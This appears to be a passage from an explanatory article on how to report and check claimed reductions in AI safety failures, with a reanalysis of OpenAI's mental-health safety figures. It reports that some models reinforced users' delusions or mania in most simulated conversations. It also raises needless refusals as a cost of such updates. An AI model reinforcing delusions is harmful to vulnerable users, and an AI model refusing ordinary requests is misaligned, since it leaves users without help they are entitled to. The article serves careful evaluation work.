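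Few trials follow the rule to report both relative and absolute effects. Reviews put the share at 8% to 20%, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. The British drug industry's code of practice, quoted in *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021*, forbids citing a relative risk without the absolute risk but allows the absolute risk on its own. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests relaxing the rule to report both, since the rate in each group plus either kind of effect arguably conveys the full picture. That seems right for specialists, who can easily convert one measure to the other. Most other readers won't, so the counts are essential, and adding the second measure takes little effort and helps those readers.

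Standards for AI tests focus on details other than the size of an intervention's effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes the number of test items, the exact model versions, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders. It has no item for effect size because it concerns what a model can do, not what a change to the model achieved. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) also deals mainly with capability tests, but two of its rules apply to measuring interventions. Evaluators should use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model they compare, and they should check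 automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

### What to put in the report

A report on a safety intervention should give:

- the exact systems behind each rate, and every difference between them, including filters and other safeguards outside the model
- for every context, the number of failures and outputs for both systems, with the number of distinct prompts and attempts per prompt
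- if both systems answered the same prompts, how many results changed in each direction
- one absolute measure and one relative or log-scale measure for each context, with an interval around the effect itself (trial reports often give an interval for each group instead)
- the weights behind any average
- the grader's true and false positive rates, measured separately on outputs from each system
- how the testers chose the prompts, and whether they drew fresh baseline outputs afterwards
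- the number of separate training runs, if the intervention involves training
- what got worse, such as needless refusals or lost abilities.

For the running example, the core of such a report fits in a small table. A negative value means that failures may have increased.

| Context | Failures without the intervention | Failures with it | Absolute difference (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
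|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary use | 10 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) | 50% (−46% to 83%) |
| B: pressured agent tasks | 200 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 8 points (4.8 to 11.2) | 40% (26% to 51%) |
| C: adversarial prompts | 900 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 | 15 points (11.7 to 18.3) | 17% (13% to 20%) |

### Which measure to lead with

Someone deciding whether to deploy the intervention needs the absolute difference first, calculated for the expected mix of traffic and preferably given as a count. With 99% of outputs from A, 0.9% from B and 0.1% from C, failures fall from 12,600 to 6,780 per million outputs. If the intervention also adds 10 needless refusals per 1,000 outputs, the decision-maker can weigh 5,820 fewer failures against 10,000 more refusals per million outputs. "Failures fell by 46%" describes the same result but can't be compared directly with the number of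 added refusals.

Someone comparing methods may not need to choose a measure. If every method starts from the same model and is tested on the same prompts, the baseline is the same and every measure ranks the methods by their remaining failure rate, so the report can list those rates. The choice matters when the baselines differ, and the best remedy is to rerun the methods from a common starting point. If that isn't possible, the report should give both the relative reduction and the odds ratio and point out any disagreement between them.

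A report meant to help readers predict the effect in a new context should lead with the ratio that best predicted contexts left out of the fit, and it should tell readers to measure their own baseline. If the old and new baselines are both below about 10%, the relative reduction is good enough, because it predicts about as well as the other ratios and more people understand it. A security team that expects repeated attacks instead needs the failure rate at a stated number of attempts.

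### OpenAI's October 2025 announcement

Published claims rarely include all of this, so checking them depends largely on what a reader can reconstruct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a useful case because it gives three kinds of evidence for one update. Its headline claim is that the update led to a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of the desired behavior.

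| Area | Reduction in production traffic | Reduction according to clinicians | Compliant responses on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% → 97% |

The first two results columns give relative reductions in failures, but the last gives success rates. Subtracting the success rates from 100% makes them comparable in form.

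| Area | Failure rate on automated tests | Absolute difference | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% → 8% | 65 points | 89% | 0.03 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 14 points | 61% | 0.33 |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 47 points | 94% | 0.03 |

Self-harm improved least on every measure. Psychosis and mania improved more than emotional reliance in percentage points but less in relative terms, and their odds ratios are almost the same. (The 65-point drop for psychosis and the 65% reduction in production are unrelated numbers that happen to match.)

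OpenAI gives no confidence intervals, but each test had more than 1,000 conversations, so we can estimate them roughly. With exactly 1,000 independent conversations per model, the intervals for the relative reduction would be 86% to 91% for psychosis and mania, 51% to 69% for self-harm, and 91% to 96% for emotional reliance. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern. A bigger one is that OpenAI deliberately selected conversations likely to go wrong, so the percentage-point drops don't apply to ordinary traffic.

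### Checking the figures against the system card

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the scores to three decimals. They rise from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. These scores match the announcement if OpenAI cut its percentages to whole numbers without rounding. The lost precision matters near a perfect score. The remaining failure rate for emotional reliance is 2.4%, a fifth lower than the 3% implied by the announcement, and the relative reduction is 95%.

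The announcement describes these scores as compliance with desired behavior, but the addendum defines them as the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's content policy. A response can follow the policy and still fall well short of the desired behavior, so a reader can't be sure which standard the 92% refers to.

The self-harm figures in the announcement and the addendum don't match. On the addendum's two self-harm tests, scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890. Failures therefore fell by 47% and 44% in relative terms, compared with 61% in the announcement. Both starting scores are above 80%, so no weighted average of them could give the announcement's starting score of 77%. OpenAI must have used a different set of conversations or a different scoring rule for the announcement, and it doesn't explain which.

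The addendum also reports possible side effects that the announcement omits. On a test of factual questions, the share of hallucinated answers rose from 49% to 52%, and the score for extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Both changes are small and could be noise. Neither document reports whether the model became more likely to treat ordinary users as if they were in crisis, which is the most obvious possible side effect of this update.

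### What the production figures leave out

The production reductions of 65%, 65% and about 80% convert into risk ratios of 0.35, 0.35 and about 0.20. They can't be converted into absolute differences or odds ratios because OpenAI doesn't publish the failure rate before or after the update.

It does publish how often the relevant conversations occur. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.03%. The table combines these shares with three invented baselines. The calculation assumes that each message gets one response and that the published reduction applies to all such messages.

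| Area | Relevant messages per million | Failures prevented per million messages, if 1% failed before | If 10% failed | If 50% failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 100 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 500 | 3.25 | 32.5 | 162.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 300 | 2.4 | 24 | 120 |

The announcement is compatible with every column. The absolute benefit could vary fiftyfold across this table, so prevalence gives only an upper limit on that benefit. Platformer converted the weekly shares of users into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. It got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicidal intent and emotional attachment. These people might have received a bad response, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many did.

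OpenAI's system for finding these conversations also flags harmless ones, which makes failure rates hard to measure. For psychosis and mania, suppose it finds all 100 relevant messages in a million and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags about 1,100 messages, of which only one in 11 is relevant. If the model never fails on the harmless ones, the measured failure rates before and after the update are both about one-eleventh of their true values, so the measured reduction is still 65%. This is a good reason to distrust a production failure rate, but not to withhold it, since OpenAI could publish the rate with this warning.

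The production reductions also lack intervals. If the 65% came from 100 failures before the update and 35 after, among equal numbers of responses, the interval would be about 49% to 76%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) said similar measurements for the company's next models had "wide error bars", because undesired responses were so rare and the trials relatively small. It reported only the direction of each change. The October figures may be based on more traffic, but readers can't check this.

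OpenAI attributes that 65% for self-harm to the improved model together with "additional safeguards", so the figure doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone.

### The clinicians' ratings

The reductions the clinicians found are much smaller than those on the automated tests, but they were measured against a different model. The psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, whereas the automated and production comparisons used the version of GPT-5 released on August 15.

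The different baselines can be at most part of the explanation. If clinicians and automated graders had measured the same thing on similar conversations, the new model's failure rate for psychosis and mania would be 0.61 times GPT-4o's and 0.11 times the August model's. The August model would then have failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o, and almost ten times as often for emotional reliance. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI had just released the August model as an improvement, so the prompts or the standards of judgment probably differed a lot. Prompts selected because recent GPT-5 models failed on them would produce this pattern.

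Disagreement among clinicians could also have made the reported reductions too small. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. If each response had a correct verdict and clinicians erred independently, equally often in both directions, that agreement would mean each was right about 82% to 87% of the time. At 85% accuracy, a measured 39% reduction, from 50% to 30.5%, would correspond to a true reduction of 56%.

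Each value of n probably counts the responses from all models together, because the three values add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800" responses. If half of the 677 responses came from each model and GPT-4o's failure rate was 50%, the 39% reduction would have an interval of 26% to 50%. If GPT-4o's failure rate was 20%, the interval would be 13% to 57%.

An outside study seems to contradict the clinicians, but it is weak evidence against an improvement as large as 39%. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, describes research in which clinicians rated replies to 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 matched ordinary prompts, without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written them. They found no difference between GPT-4o and the paid version of GPT-5. If the ratings are treated as yes or no, a comparison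 with 79 psychotic prompts per model would detect a 39% reduction only about 70% of the time if the baseline failure rate were 50%, and about a quarter of the time if it were 20%.

The 26 in the article's headline is an odds ratio comparing psychotic with ordinary prompts, but the headline presents it as a ratio of probabilities, which is a common mistake. If 5% of replies to ordinary prompts were inappropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of replies to psychotic prompts were inappropriate. That would make inappropriate replies about 12 times as likely, rather than 26.

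### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later changes that help ChatGPT notice danger building up over one or more conversations. It gives less information about the size of the effect than the October announcement did. In long single conversations, "safe-response performance improved by" 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gives no rates, counts or intervals, and doesn't say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points.

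All four results below could appear in an announcement as a 50% improvement.

| Safe responses | Rise in points | Relative rise | Relative reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% | 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 60% → 90% | 30 | 50% | 75% |
| 40% → 90% | 50 | 125% | 83% |
| 80% → 90% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |

Because the rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, the rate before the change was at most 67% if the 50% is a relative rise, and at most 50% if it is a rise in percentage points. Either way, the model was failing on at least a third of these deliberately difficult conversations before the change.

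OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published ten days earlier, gives rates, but they don't supply the missing baseline. The model scored 91.3% on a self-harm test with simulated users, and a 39% rise from there, whether relative or in percentage points, would exceed 100%. The card's emotional reliance results also show how success rates can make a large relative change look small. The score fell from 99.5% for the previous model to 96.3%, so failures rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7% of messages. OpenAI calls the models "largely comparable" and the change not statistically significant. A rise that large would be insignificant only if the test had the statistical weight of at most about 200 independent messages per model, so the test couldn't rule out a serious deterioration either.

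The May update improves on October in one respect. OpenAI checked ordinary conversations for side effects and found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the new context. In September 2026, the company also released an open test that outsiders can use to measure models themselves (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

Fuller reporting is feasible even on this subject. In August 2026, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, along with the transcripts, grading rules and over a million grading results. Some older models, including GPT-4o, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%. These ranges cover different companies' models, so they don't isolate the effect of any one intervention, but readers can use the data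 to calculate other measures or group the models differently.

### Questions for any claim of "reduced by X%"

1. From what rate to what rate? Without the baseline, the claim is only a risk ratio. Multiply it by a baseline from your own setting, or show the result for several.
2. X percent of what? It could be failures, acceptable outputs or percentage points. If only success rates are available, subtract them from 100% before comparing anything.
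3. Compared with which system? Look for a change of model, safeguards or number of attempts between the two rates.
4. Which prompts, and who chose them? If the testers picked prompts that the old system failed on, ask for new baseline outputs and don't apply the drop to ordinary traffic.
5. How many failures did the testers observe? The number of outputs can be large and the evidence still thin. With fewer than about 70 rare failures in total, a test of equal size for both systems can easily miss a real halving.
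6. Who graded the outputs, and how often were they wrong on each system? A single agreement rate for all outputs doesn't answer this.
7. Is X an average or the best of several results? Ask for the result in each context and the weights, and look for contexts that got worse.
8. What did the reduction cost? If the report omits needless refusals, a model that refused everything could have produced the same headline.
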